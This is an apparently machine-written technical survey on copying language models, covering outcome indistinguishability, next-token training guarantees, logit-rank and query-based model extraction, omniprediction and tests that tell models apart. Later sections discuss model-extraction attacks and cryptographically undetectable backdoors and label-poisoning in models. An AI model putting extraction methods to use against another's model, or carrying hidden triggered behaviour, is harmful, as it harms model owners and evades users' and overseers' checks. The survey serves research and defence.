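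### Describing all of the distribution or part of it

In *Beyond Bernoulli*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2022) extended outcome indistinguishability to outcomes with many possible values. In their strictest version, *generative OI*, the copy assigns each prompt a probability distribution over answers. A distinguisher receives the prompt, an answer and the whole distribution, and its advantage must be at most ε.

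The copier again corrects the copy whenever a distinguisher detects it, but now multiplies probabilities instead of shifting them. The copy can start by giving every answer the same probability. If a distinguisher accepts the target's answers more often than the copy's, the copier multiplies the probability of every answer the distinguisher accepts by e^(ε/2). If the distinguisher accepts the target's answers less often, the factor is e^(−ε/2). The copier then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Each correction lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence between target and copy, averaged over prompts, by at least ε²/4. With |Y| possible answers, the divergence starts at no more than ln|Y|, so there are at most 4 ln|Y|/ε² corrections. The table shows this limit for ε = 0.1.

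| Answer | Possible answers | Corrections at most |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 280 |
| One token | 50,000 | 4,300 |
| Ten tokens | 10⁴⁷ | 43,000 |
| A hundred tokens | 10⁴⁷⁰ | 430,000 |

The number of corrections and the number of examples both grow only in proportion to the length of the text. For N distinguishers, the number of examples is about log|Y| · log N/ε⁴. The rescaling is the slow step because it adds up the probabilities of all possible answers, so learning the copy and running it both take time proportional to |Y|.

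Distinguishers are easier to fool when they aren't given the copy's distribution. The copier can then estimate their acceptance rates once, from about log N/ε² examples, regardless of the number of possible answers. It can also rescale once at the end instead of after every correction. But rescaling even once requires a sum over all possible answers, which is infeasible when there are 10⁴⁷ of them. Dwork and colleagues recommend looking for structure in the target that makes the sum easier.

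One option is to assume a simple shape for the distribution. If the answers are numbers, for instance, the copy could predict a mean and a variance for each prompt and draw its answer from the normal distribution they define. This works only if the assumption is roughly right. When the target's answers are far from normal, some efficient distinguisher detects every copy of this kind.

The copier can also predict a few statistics and leave the rest of the distribution unspecified. Under *existential OI*, the predicted statistics pass if at least one complete model with those statistics fools all the distinguishers. A single model must fool them all, because a wrong prediction can pass each distinguisher separately. Suppose the target answers ¼ or ½ with equal probability, so its mean is ⅜, and the copier wrongly predicts a mean of ½. One distinguisher accepts answers up to ½, and another accepts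 answers up to ¼. A model that always answers ½ has the predicted mean and fools the first. A model that answers 0 or 1 by coin toss also has that mean, and it fools the second. But a model that fools both never answers above ½, and half the time its answer is ¼ or less, so its mean cannot exceed ⅜.

A still weaker version, *oblivious OI*, allows only distinguishers whose acceptance rate depends solely on the statistics in question. For means, this is again equivalent to a form of multicalibration. Variances are harder because one can infer little about the variance on individual prompts from a group's variance without also knowing the means. For example, if the target always answers 0 to half the prompts and always answers 1 to the rest, the variance on each prompt is 0, but the variance of all the answers together is ¼. Dwork and colleagues show that if the distinguishers don't receive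 the predicted means, a copier can pass by predicting a variance of 0 for every prompt, whatever the true variances are.

Statistics can show how long a model's replies are on average, but nobody can generate replies from them.

### Huge tables and endless sequences

Hu, Livni-Navon and Reingold (2023), in *Generative Models of Huge Objects*, treat the target as one fixed object of exponential size, such as a table with an answer for each of 2ⁿ prompts. The copy is a random procedure that generates whole tables. They want it to fool the distinguishers and also to be *truthful*, which means that every table it generates has some global property exactly. For example, if the target answers yes to exactly k prompts, every generated table should too. Fooling efficient distinguishers doesn't guarantee this, because none of them can count the yes answers in a table with 2¹⁰⁰ entries. A copy that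 tosses a separate coin for each prompt usually won't produce exactly k yes answers. Their algorithm divides the k yes answers between the two halves of the table, then between the quarters, and so on. Its estimates of how many belong in each part become less reliable at each level, so it stops before it reaches single prompts and finds the remaining assignments by solving a game between the copier and the distinguishers.

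The guarantee is much weaker when the answers are long. For answers of n bits, Hu and colleagues give an efficient copier only against distinguishers that look at one bit of the answer on some set of prompts, and the copier needs a weak agnostic learner for those sets. These distinguishers cannot detect relations between bits. Suppose the target answers with all zeros on half the prompts and all ones on the other half, with no recognisable pattern to which prompts get which answer. A copy that tosses a coin for each bit passes, even though any two bits of its answer differ half the time and the target's bits always match.

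Long answers cause difficulty because they make the target sparse. If a line joins each prompt to its answer, there are 2ⁿ lines out of 2²ⁿ possible ones. A distinguisher that picks a prompt and an answer at random and checks whether a line joins them will almost always find none, and it would get the same result from a copy with no lines at all.

Hu and colleagues also prove that no efficient copier can fool distinguishers that look up a model's answers to prompts of their choice. Their proof needs only one distinguisher for each prompt, which looks up the answer to that prompt and accepts if it is yes. To fool all of these distinguishers, the copy must be close to the target on every prompt, and learning such a copy would take exponentially many examples.

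Farina and Perdomo avoid the exponential sum by predicting one outcome at a time. At each step, their algorithm, Defensive Generation, receives a context, outputs a distribution for the next outcome and then receives the real outcome. The outcomes need not follow a fixed distribution, and an adversary may even choose them. After T steps, the difference between a distinguisher's average output on the real outcomes and its average on simulated ones is on the order of 1/√T.

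For generated text, the context is the text so far and the outcome is the next token. Suppose a fixed network turns each context into a list of numbers whose squares add up to at most 1. Each distinguisher scores the possible next tokens by weighted sums of these numbers, and the squares of all its weights also add up to at most 1. After T tokens, the gap is at most 4/√T for all of these infinitely many distinguishers, so it is at most 0.01 after 160,000 tokens. Earlier methods for outcomes with more than two values had to go through the distinguishers one by one. The time per step grows polynomially with the size of the vocabulary and logarithmically with the number of steps so far.

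Another example shows how weak the guarantee can be when the class of distinguishers is restricted. The algorithm forecasts each day's rainfall in all 50 US states together. Its forecasts have the right averages and the right correlations between states when checked with linear functions of the weather data. But each forecast puts all of its probability on just 51 rainfall patterns. A distinguisher that could compare the day's rain with that list would show almost immediately that the forecast was wrong, but the guarantee covers only distinguishers that are limited to the forecast's means and covariances.

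For text, the guarantee covers single tokens that follow real text. A copy that passes this test may still fail when it generates several tokens in a row. For example, a trigram model chooses each word based on the previous two. Its three-word sequences can look normal even though its sentences make no sense, and a distinguisher that examines longer passages would detect this.

### Distinguishers that read k tokens

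Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, ask whether training a model to predict the next token also makes longer passages look right. Their target P produces documents of n tokens. A distinguisher reads a real document up to some position, followed by k tokens that are either the real continuation or a continuation by the copy Q. Let dᵢ be its answer, 0 or 1, when the k tokens start at position i. Its advantage is an average over real documents y and over all positions:

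$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[d_i(x)\mid x_{<i}=y_{<i}\big]-d_i(y)\Big)\right].$$

Suppose the distinguisher outputs 1 when the k tokens contain a grammatical error. If 1% of the real continuations contain one and 6% of the copy's do, the distinguisher's advantage is 0.05. This setup is outcome indistinguishability with the beginning of the document as the prompt and the next k tokens as the answer.

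Averaging over positions gives rare defects little weight. With k = 10 and documents of 1,000 tokens, a defect in one token is visible from at most ten starting positions, so it adds at most 0.01 to the advantage. A model could get the last digit of every long calculation wrong and still pass with ε = 0.1.

### How a distinguisher lowers the loss

If a distinguisher with advantage α exists, one can improve the copy by making the continuations it flags less likely. The new probability of a block of k tokens, given the text before it, is

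$$Q'(\text{block}\mid\text{prefix})=\frac{Q(\text{block}\mid\text{prefix})\,e^{-\alpha d}}{Z},$$

where d is the distinguisher's answer on that block and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This is almost the same correction as in generative OI, but here the blocks overlap. The tokens in positions 1 to 10 and those in positions 2 to 11 can't both be separate blocks. Cao and Vempala therefore sort the starting positions into k groups. For k = 10, one group is 1, 11, 21 and so on, and the next is 2, 12, 22 and so on. Blocks in the same group don't overlap, and in at least one group the distinguisher's average advantage is about α or more. They reweight every block in that group.

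The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target's documents and the copy's is a sum over these blocks, with each block scored after a real prefix. Reweighting a block lowers its term by at least α times the distinguisher's advantage on it, minus α²/2. With about n/k blocks and an average advantage of α, the total falls by about α²n/(2k). The bound that Cao and Vempala prove is half of this:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q')\le D(P\,\|\,Q)-\frac{\alpha^2 n}{4k}.$$

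If they reweighted only the best single block, the improvement wouldn't grow with n, and longer documents would need more rounds of correction.

Language models train on the *next-token loss*, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave the actual next token. This loss times n equals the divergence plus the target's entropy, which does not depend on the copy. The reweighting therefore lowers the loss by at least α²/(4k) per token. For k = 10 and α = 0.1, that is 0.01/40 = 0.00025 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

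This is useful even if nobody finds the distinguisher. Suppose a network has the lowest loss of any network its size, and some small distinguisher has an advantage above 0.1 against it. Building the distinguisher into the network would produce a somewhat larger network with a loss at least 0.00025 lower. So if the best network of that larger size isn't at least 0.00025 better, no small distinguisher has an advantage above 0.1 against the original network. Minimising the loss is enough, as in the earlier theorem that networks with the smallest squared error for their size are usually multicalibrated.

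### Training two sizes

Cao and Vempala turn this reasoning into a training procedure for recurrent neural networks, which process text one token at a time and carry information forward in a set of memory nodes.

1. Pick a random whole number j from a large range.
2. Among networks with c₁j² nodes and c₂j memory nodes, find the one with the lowest next-token loss. The constants c₁ and c₂ don't depend on j.
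3. Do the same for j + 1.
4. If the larger network's loss is lower by less than ε²/(4k), which is 0.00025 per token for k = 10 and ε = 0.1, output the smaller network. Otherwise, move up one size and compare again.

Two sizes are usually enough because the loss can't keep falling. A network that gives all 50,000 tokens the same probability has a loss of about 10.8 nats. The loss is never negative, so it can drop by 0.00025 at most about 43,000 times as the networks grow. If the range contains ten times as many sizes, the first comparison succeeds with probability at least 0.9. (This is also the limit on the number of corrections for ten-token answers in generative OI, since both arguments count how often the divergence can fall.)

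The copy needs on the order of k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴ nodes to fool all distinguishers with at most ℓ nodes, regardless of document length. For k = 10, ε = 0.1 and ℓ = 1,000, that is about a billion nodes, ignoring the constant factor.

The square of k/ε² in this bound comes from the memory nodes. To reweight a block, the network has to try out possible continuations while keeping track of its position in the real text, so it needs a second set of memory nodes as scratch space. The memory grows by a fixed amount with each reweighting, and the network adds a copy of it each time, so the total size grows with the square of the number of reweightings. A simpler construction would duplicate the whole network at every step, doubling its size each time.

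The running time is much worse, because computing Z means going through every possible continuation of k tokens. Even with only two kinds of token and k = 10, each reweighting multiplies the time per token by about 10,000, and the proof allows for thousands of reweightings. If the distinguishers take time τ, the bound for the copy is

$$\tau\cdot(k2^k)^{O(k/\varepsilon^2)}.$$

The numbers inside the network can also be long. The bound on their length doesn't depend on document length, but it includes a term of k³/ε⁴ bits, which is ten million bits for k = 10 and ε = 0.1.

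### Copying from the target's text

If the training documents are the target model's outputs, this becomes a theorem about copying. A copier that sees only the target's text and trains with the usual next-token loss gets a copy that small distinguishers can't tell from the target over k tokens. The theorem fixes the target before the distinguishers, so the distinguishers include small ones with the target's secret built in.

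The theorem assumes that the copier can find the network with the lowest loss, so it doesn't contradict the hardness of noisy parity, which the copy would have to learn if ε is small enough. For this target, finding that network is at least as hard as finding the secret. In practice, people train networks by gradient descent, which doesn't guarantee the lowest loss. If training leaves the larger network even 0.00025 nats above its minimum, the comparison can make it look as if no improvement is possible when a distinguisher still exists.

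Cao and Vempala also leave open how much text the copier needs. The loss in the theorem is an average over everything the target might write, and a network can have a low loss on its training text but a higher loss on new text.

The theorem also assumes that the copy is continuing a real document. When the copy writes a long text by itself, its own words soon become the prefix, and the theorem doesn't cover what follows. The hybrid argument can't extend the guarantee to long texts, because turning a distinguisher for long texts into one for a single block requires the copy to write the remaining blocks. The copy may be far too large to run inside the distinguishers it fools. A larger k covers longer passages, but the running time then grows enormously.

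A simpler bound avoids the assumption about training and applies to distinguishers of any size. If the copy's loss is within δ of the lowest possible loss, which is the target's entropy per token, then no distinguisher that reads k tokens has an advantage above √(kδ/2). For k = 10, a gap of 0.002 nats keeps every advantage to at most 0.1. A copier that has only text usually can't measure the gap, because the target's entropy is unknown. If the target's probabilities are also available, the copier can measure the gap by comparing the two models' losses on the target's text.

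### Easy to check and hard to complete

The long running time is sometimes unavoidable. Cao and Vempala consider prompts such as "The prime factors of 49990139543 are", but with much larger numbers. Their target picks two large random primes, multiplies them and writes a sentence that gives the product followed by its factors. This is easy for a program that picks the primes first, but a language model writes from left to right, so it has to write the product and then find its factors. If factoring such products is hard, as most cryptographers believe, every efficient language model is at total variation distance at least 0.99 from this target once the numbers are long enough.

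A distinguisher can easily check the sentence by multiplying the factors and testing whether they are prime. Like checking a signature, this requires no secret. Unlike new signatures, new factoring sentences are easy to produce for anyone who chooses the primes first, so the difficulty comes entirely from having to write the product before its factors. A program with private memory could pick two primes, write their product and then write the primes. The language models in the theorem can't do this because their next-token probabilities depend only on the text so far. Even a program with private memory couldn't finish a sentence that someone else had started.

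The theorem still guarantees a copy of modest size for this target. Such a copy can in effect factor the number by trying every possible continuation and moving probability away from the wrong ones, which takes exponential time. For targets with more structure, Cao and Vempala expect that faster methods, such as dynamic programming, could replace this search.

I think the factoring example matters more for copying a collection of documents than for copying a language model. People often work out an answer before they write the question, so their documents can be hard to continue from left to right. A language model that answers prompts at a reasonable speed can't be a target of this kind, because it would have to factor the numbers itself.

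### Asking for scores instead of lowering the standard

A copier that can't meet the strict standard from text alone could ask for better access to the target. Some commercial interfaces let users submit any text and see the logarithms of the model's next-token probabilities. With such queries, a copier can meet the strict standard for every model in the linear family of Golowich and colleagues, including noisy parity.

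The queries work because of a regularity in the scores. Suppose a table has a row for each possible beginning of a text and a column for each pair of a continuation and a next token. Each entry is the token's score after that beginning and continuation. The model has *logit rank* d if d of the rows are enough to express every other row as a weighted sum. A copier that knows those rows and the right weights for a text can work out how the model continues it.

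Golowich and colleagues tried this on OLMo-1b, a small open language model. They expressed a prompt as a weighted sum of unrelated prompts, some of them random jumbles of tokens, and generated a continuation by querying only the unrelated ones. The resulting predictions were closer to the model's own than those of an earlier training checkpoint. However, they first had to query the model on the original prompt with other continuations to find the weights.

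Real models have low logit rank only approximately. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) therefore extends the guarantee to models whose table is close, on average, to one of rank d. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time and produces a copy that can generate text efficiently. The total variation distance between copy and target is small if the rank-d approximation error is small enough relative to d, the vocabulary size and the text length.

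For the theorem to apply, the error has to shrink like 1/d^C, where d is the rank and C is some large constant. In a test on OLMo2-1b with 4,000 beginnings and 4,000 continuations, it shrank only like 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank, so the theorem doesn't yet cover models like this one. Golowich and colleagues also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on a small model of children's stories. The copy, of rank 4,000, wrote readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

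Score queries help only with targets that have this kind of structure. Pseudorandom functions are hard to learn even with queries, so a language model that computes one can't have low logit rank.

Hiding the scores doesn't always protect a target. For noisy parity with a 1,000-bit secret, a copier can query the target 21 times on each prompt that contains a single 1 and take the majority answer for each prompt. This recovers the whole secret with more than 99% probability.

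## When a copy that passes is good enough to use

A copier that recovers a noisy parity's secret has a copy that works for any purpose. Most copies contain errors, and how much the errors matter depends on what people use the copy for.

### What counts as a successful copy

Security researchers study copying as *model extraction*, in which an attacker queries a model on someone else's server and builds a substitute. Some attackers want to steal a valuable product, while others want a copy to study in private before they attack the original. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, define three goals for them:

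- *Functional equivalence*: the copy gives the same output as the target on every possible input.
- *Fidelity*: the copy's label matches the target's as often as possible on inputs from a chosen distribution.
- *Task accuracy*: the copy's label is correct as often as possible, whatever the target's label is.

Someone who steals a model may care only about the copy's accuracy, but someone who uses the copy to look for the target's weaknesses needs it to make the same mistakes. A copy can be as accurate as the target and still make different mistakes. For example, if a yes-or-no classifier and its copy are each right on 90% of inputs but are never wrong on the same input, they agree on only 80% of inputs.

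If the target always gives the same answer to a prompt, a copy with fidelity 1 − ε is within total variation distance ε of the target, so it passes every test on those prompts. The converse fails, since the coin-flip copy in the world of hidden halves passes every efficient test with a fidelity of only ½. If the target's answers are random, a copy can match the target's likelier answer on every prompt and still fail. Suppose the target answers yes to every prompt with probability 0.6 and the copy always answers yes. A distinguisher that outputs 1 on yes then has an advantage of 0.4.

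Task accuracy compares the copy's answers with the correct answers instead of the target's answers. A distinguisher that knows the correct answers can output 1 whenever the answer it receives is correct, so a copy that passes must have accuracy within ε of the target's. If the target is right 90% of the time, a thief would prefer a copy that is right 97% of the time to an exact copy, but this distinguisher has advantage 0.07 against the more accurate copy, which therefore fails if ε is less than 0.07.

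Functional equivalence is the only goal that covers every input, and it can be very hard to reach. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks that output zero on all but a tiny part of the input space, so a copier may have to search nearly everywhere to find that part. With 256 possible values per pixel, a network 30 neurons wide can require about 10²⁴ queries. Equivalence is also hard to verify. Even with both networks' weights, deciding whether they ever differ is NP-hard, because one can build two networks that differ only on the solutions of a difficult puzzle. Fidelity is a more realistic goal, but *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which copies reached at most 93.4% fidelity, even though the copier had the target's training data and training settings.

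### Passing without being useful

In the last-bit example by Casacuberta and colleagues, a copy that outputs the first bit passes every *order-blind* distinguisher (one that ignores the order of the bits) but is useless for predicting the target. The table uses three-bit prompts to show how calibration fixes this.

| Copy's probability of yes | Largest advantage of an order-blind distinguisher | Calibrated | Right if one picks the likelier answer |
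|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the first bit is a one, otherwise 0 | 0 | no | 50% |
| Always ½ | 0.25 | yes | 50% |
| Fraction of ones in the prompt | 0 | yes | 75% |

Recalibrating the first-bit copy doesn't help. The target outputs yes half the time whichever probability the copy assigns, so recalibration changes both probabilities to ½. The new copy then fails an order-blind test in which the distinguisher outputs 1 when the answer matches the majority of the bits. The distinguisher outputs 1 for 75% of the target's answers and 50% of the copy's.

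The last copy is both calibrated and multiaccurate. If two of the three bits are ones, the last bit is a one two thirds of the time, which is the probability the copy gives. Picking its more likely answer is the same as taking a majority vote of the bits, and no rule that ignores the bits' order can do better. A user does better to act on the copy's probability than on an answer it generates, because its generated answers match the target's only 67% of the time.

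To make a copy both multiaccurate and calibrated, the algorithm of Gopalan and colleagues corrects it until it is multiaccurate, recalibrates it, and repeats. Each step lowers the squared error, so the process has to end. In the example, recalibrating the first-bit copy lowers the error from 0.5 to 0.25, and correcting it against order-blind distinguishers can then lower it to 0.17.

### Distinguishers that compute users' losses

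Gopalan and colleagues extend this idea from guessing to other decisions. Suppose a user who takes action t loses ℓ(y, t) when the outcome is y. For example, Gopalan and Hu consider someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting wet. If the chance of rain is v, the average loss is 0.1 × (1 − v) with the umbrella and 0.9 × v without it, so carrying it is better when v is above 10%. Let k_ℓ(v) be the best action for someone who trusts the stated probability v.

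The user could instead ignore the probabilities and follow a simple rule c from some benchmark class, such as "carry an umbrella if the morning is cloudy". For each loss and each rule, there is a distinguisher

$$u_{\ell,c}(x,y,v)=\ell(y,c(x))-\ell(y,k_\ell(v)),$$

which computes how much more the rule loses than trusting the copy does. A copy satisfies *loss outcome indistinguishability* (loss OI) if the average of each u on real outcomes is within α of its average on simulated ones.

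In the simulated world, the copy's probabilities are true by construction, so no rule beats trusting them and the average of u is at least zero. In the real world it is therefore at least −α, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y^*,k_\ell(p(x)))\big]\le\min_{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y^*,c(x))\big]+\alpha$$

for every loss in the family. This guarantee is called *omniprediction*. It lets users with different losses all rely on one copy, and each of them does nearly as well as with the benchmark rule that suits them best. With a copied model, y* is the target's answer. It might be a bank program's decision on a loan application, which an applicant wants to predict before paying a fee to apply.

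Suppose it rains on 20% of days, but the copy always says 5%. Someone who trusts the copy never carries an umbrella and loses 0.18 a day on average, while someone who always carries one loses 0.08. Here u is the loss from always carrying an umbrella minus the loss from trusting the copy, so its average on real outcomes is 0.08 − 0.18 = −0.10. On simulated outcomes, where it rains on 5% of days, its average is 0.095 − 0.045 = 0.05. The distinguisher therefore detects a gap of 0.15, which is more than the 0.10 a day that the user loses by trusting the copy instead of always carrying an umbrella.

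Loss OI follows from two simpler conditions. *Decision OI* requires the average loss from trusting the copy to be nearly the same on real and simulated outcomes, and *hypothesis OI* requires the same of every benchmark rule. For an action t, let ∂ℓ(t) = ℓ(1, t) − ℓ(0, t), the change in loss when the outcome is 1 rather than 0. It is 0.9 without the umbrella and −0.1 with it. For any way of choosing actions, the gap between real and simulated loss is the average of (y* − p(x)) · ∂ℓ(t), so hypothesis OI is a form of multiaccuracy and decision OI is a form of calibration. Decision OI can be much weaker than full calibration. The umbrella user needs the forecast's errors to balance only across two groups of days, those with and without an umbrella, not at every stated probability.

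Omniprediction, the weaker requirement, takes fewer examples to meet. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, prove that a copier needs on the order of 1/ε^2.5 examples in the worst case to be both multiaccurate and calibrated at each stated probability. About 1/ε² examples are enough for omniprediction when the benchmark class is simple. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, omniprediction takes 10,000 examples instead of 100,000. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, show that a copy can achieve the 1/ε² rate while always giving the same probabilities for the same prompt.

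### Useful copies that fail

Omniprediction doesn't imply that a copy passes even the simplest test. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the target answers yes if a random prompt has an odd number of ones, and each benchmark rule uses only one bit. No single bit helps to predict the answer, so a copy that always gives yes a probability of ½ is as useful as any benchmark rule. If we raise that probability to 1 on odd prompts and leave it at ½ on even ones, the new copy is at least as useful for every user, because moving a probability towards the truth never increases the expected loss of someone who trusts it. But the new copy answers yes 75% of the time and the target only 50%, so a distinguisher that outputs the answer has an advantage of 0.25 against the new copy and 0 against the less accurate one.

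Each of the improved copy's decisions is at least as good as before, but someone who uses the copy to estimate how many of a thousand prompts will get a yes would still expect 750 instead of 500. Loss OI excludes this kind of error. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that loss OI is equivalent to a form of calibration combined with multiaccuracy, if the benchmark class includes every fixed action and some action has the same loss whatever happens. Under squared error, for example, predicting ½ always gives a loss of ¼. Because this neutral action has the same loss on real and simulated outcomes, comparing the copy with it tests only the copy's own decisions. Loss OI within α therefore gives decision OI within α, and subtracting this from the other comparisons gives hypothesis OI within 2α.

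Multicalibration implies omniprediction for all convex losses that change gradually with the action, but Gopalan and colleagues show that it doesn't imply loss OI for those losses. Someone who needs a copy only for making useful decisions can therefore accept a weaker guarantee than someone who needs it to pass the tests built from those decisions.

### When the prompts change

All these guarantees are averages over one distribution of prompts. Suppose a new group of users sends each prompt i at w(i) times its original frequency. A distinguisher's advantage is then the average, over the original distribution, of w(i)·f(i) times the copy's error on prompt i, where f(i) again measures how the distinguisher's output depends on the answer. If w is at most W, then w·f/W lies between −1 and 1, so it corresponds to another possible distinguisher. If the class also contains that distinguisher, the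 new advantage is at most Wε.

When the mix of prompts changes, the limit on a copy's error can grow. For example, if legal questions make up 5% of the original prompts and a law firm sends nothing else, legal questions become 20 times as common, and a tolerance of 0.01 becomes 0.2. If the class of tests can only approximate the change in prompts, the bound gets an extra term that grows with the approximation error. The copier doesn't need to see any of the new prompts in advance. Ye and Li (2026) prove a bound of this kind for multicalibrated predictors in *Multicalibration Boosting*. *HappyMap* (2023) describes an earlier result in which a multiaccurate predictor does about as well on a new population as the best reweighting of the old data within the class.

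These results assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. In medicine, a new treatment can change this relation, but a target model responds to a given prompt in the same way regardless of who sends it, until its owner updates the model.

However, the bound applies only if the class contains the right distinguishers. If the prompts in the last-bit example change so that they all begin with a one, the first-bit copy always answers yes, while the target still answers yes half the time. The advantage of a distinguisher that only outputs the answer rises from zero to ½. The bound doesn't apply here because an order-blind class cannot single out prompts by their first bit. The bound also doesn't apply to prompts that never occurred before, since no finite w can describe them.

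### Rare prompts and hidden behaviour

Rare prompts have little weight in an average, even when mistakes on them do serious harm. If a copy gives a wrong answer to one prompt in 100,000, a thousand random checks have only a 1% chance of finding the problem. But if each such mistake does 100,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, these mistakes add as much to the average loss as an ordinary mistake on every prompt would. A tester who knows what kind of prompt to worry about can write 400 of them and test the copy on those, whereas collecting 400 from ordinary use would take about 40 million prompts.

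Testers can't write prompts that trigger hidden behaviour without knowing what those prompts look like. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, on standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model's supplier can hide behaviour in it that only the holder of a secret key can trigger. Comparing the altered model's answers with the original's quickly exposes ordinary errors, but without the key, no efficient search will find even one input on which the two models differ. For some training methods, reading the model's weights and training data doesn't reveal the change either.

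Passing tests is therefore no evidence that a copy from an untrusted supplier lacks such behaviour. If instead the target has the hidden behaviour and an honest copier learns from the target's answers to ordinary prompts, the copier will almost certainly never see a prompt that triggers the behaviour, so the copy will have no examples of it to learn from.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a useful property, such as robustness, can be impossible to test for efficiently. A classifier is robust if small changes to an input don't change its answer. They describe a classifier that no efficient tester can tell from a robust one, even though the keyholder can change its answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

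How the behaviour gets into the model affects whether a defender can learn what triggers it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers behaviour that enters only through the labels of training examples, as when someone tampers with the answers in a log that a copier trains on. If training installs the behaviour, the training procedure has learned from those labels which inputs trigger it. A defender with equally many labelled examples could learn the same condition by running the same procedure. A condition that is too hard to learn from examples therefore can't get into the model this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no condition that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. The defender still needs examples of inputs that trigger the behaviour, and having the model's weights doesn't automatically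 provide them.

Sometimes one can remove hidden behaviour without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) shows how to do this when the correct answers are close to a simple function, such as a linear one. With a linear rule, the answer to x equals the answer to x + r minus the answer to r, for any r. If r is random, x + r and r each look random on their own, so neither is likely to trigger the behaviour. Few real tasks are known to have this kind of structure.

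### The case for each standard

The best argument for statistical closeness is that nobody can list a copy's future users. Let d be the average gap between the copy's probability and the true one. Gibbs and Tibshirani compare all users who trust the copy, and whose losses lie between 0 and 1, with people who know the true probabilities. The worst-off user loses between d²/210 and 2d more. A small d is therefore both necessary and sufficient to protect every such user. Closeness is also more robust when the prompts change. If no prompt becomes more than 20 times as common, d grows at most twentyfold, regardless of what the distinguishers can express.

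But getting close to the true probabilities may be impractical or impossible. Suppose each input is ten numbers and the true probability can be any function that changes gradually with them. Gibbs and Tibshirani cite a classic result that the error shrinks no faster than n^(−1/12) with n examples, so reaching 0.1 takes about 10¹² examples, ignoring constants. Fooling a million distinguishers to within 0.1 takes about 1,400, also ignoring constants. For pseudorandom targets, no efficient copier can get close, however many examples it has.

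Closeness doesn't solve the problems of rare prompts and hidden behaviour either. A copy that differs from its target on one prompt in a billion is within total variation distance 10⁻⁹, even if the difference is disastrous. Only functional equivalence rules this out, and no general method can verify it efficiently.

Defenders of indistinguishability can reply that users have limited computing power too. The definition of omniprediction reflects this by comparing a user who trusts the copy with the best rule in a class instead of with the truth. If the class contains every rule the user could run, their loss from trusting the copy is at most α higher than from anything they could have done alone.

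This reply is stronger for models of nature than for copies of models, because a customer who buys a copy of a language model might otherwise have paid to use the original. For that customer, the benchmark class should include the rule "ask the original". If the target is deterministic and the loss counts wrong guesses, this rule has zero loss, so omniprediction requires the copy's likelier answer to be wrong on at most a fraction α of prompts, which means a fidelity of at least 1 − α. A copy that replaces an available original therefore has to meet this stricter standard, while a copy that supports good decisions may be enough for someone who could never have used the original.

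## Telling real imitations from their originals

No experiment can run every efficient distinguisher on a real copy of a language model, so each study tries one or a few. If one succeeds, the copy fails any standard whose class of distinguishers includes it, but if all of them fail, a better one may still exist. Studies often report a classifier's accuracy instead of its advantage. When the two sources are equally likely, an accuracy of a corresponds to an advantage of 2a − 1, so 97% accuracy is an advantage of 0.94.

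### Naming the model behind a text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to identify which model wrote a text. They gave the same prompts to five chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and fine-tuned a language model as a classifier on 10,000 responses from each. On responses not used in training, it identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

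Word choice accounts for much of a classifier's ability to tell the chatbots apart. Accuracy was still 88.9% after Sun and colleagues shuffled the words in each response. But the chatbots also differ in content. A classifier trained on another model's paraphrases of the responses reached 91.4%, and one trained on one-paragraph summaries reached 58.1%.

The table gives results for pairs of sources. The numbers in the models' names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

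| Two sources of text | Accuracy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B | 63.1% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with greedy decoding and with random sampling | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Llama and Gemma, both trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues | 59.8% | 0.20 |
| Qwen trained on Llama's responses and Qwen trained on Gemma's | 98.9% | 0.98 |

Running Llama with greedy decoding and with random sampling shows how much the bounded and statistical standards can differ in practice. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so it gives one fixed response to each prompt. Random sampling almost never reproduces a long response word for word, so the total variation distance between the two is close to 1. Yet the classifier's advantage was only 0.19. Someone who can run the model would do far better by computing the greedy response and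 checking whether the given response matches it.

The last two rows concern copying. After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy of telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also trained one Qwen model on Llama's responses and an identical one on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell these two apart almost perfectly. In these experiments, a student's style depended more on its teacher than on the model it started from.

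These tests compare students with each other instead of with the teacher, but they still give a lower bound on how much a student differs from the teacher. The classifier's rate of answering "Llama" differs by 0.196 between the two students of ChatGPT, so its rate on ChatGPT's own responses must differ from its rate on at least one student's by 0.098 or more. That student therefore fails for any ε below 0.098. The tests give no upper bound, because both students could differ from ChatGPT in the same way.

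Resemblance is only weak evidence of copying. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on responses from five models other than Grok, then gave it Grok's responses. The classifier attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. Since it had to pick one of the five, this shows only that ChatGPT was the closest match among them.

### Testing a served model with many samples

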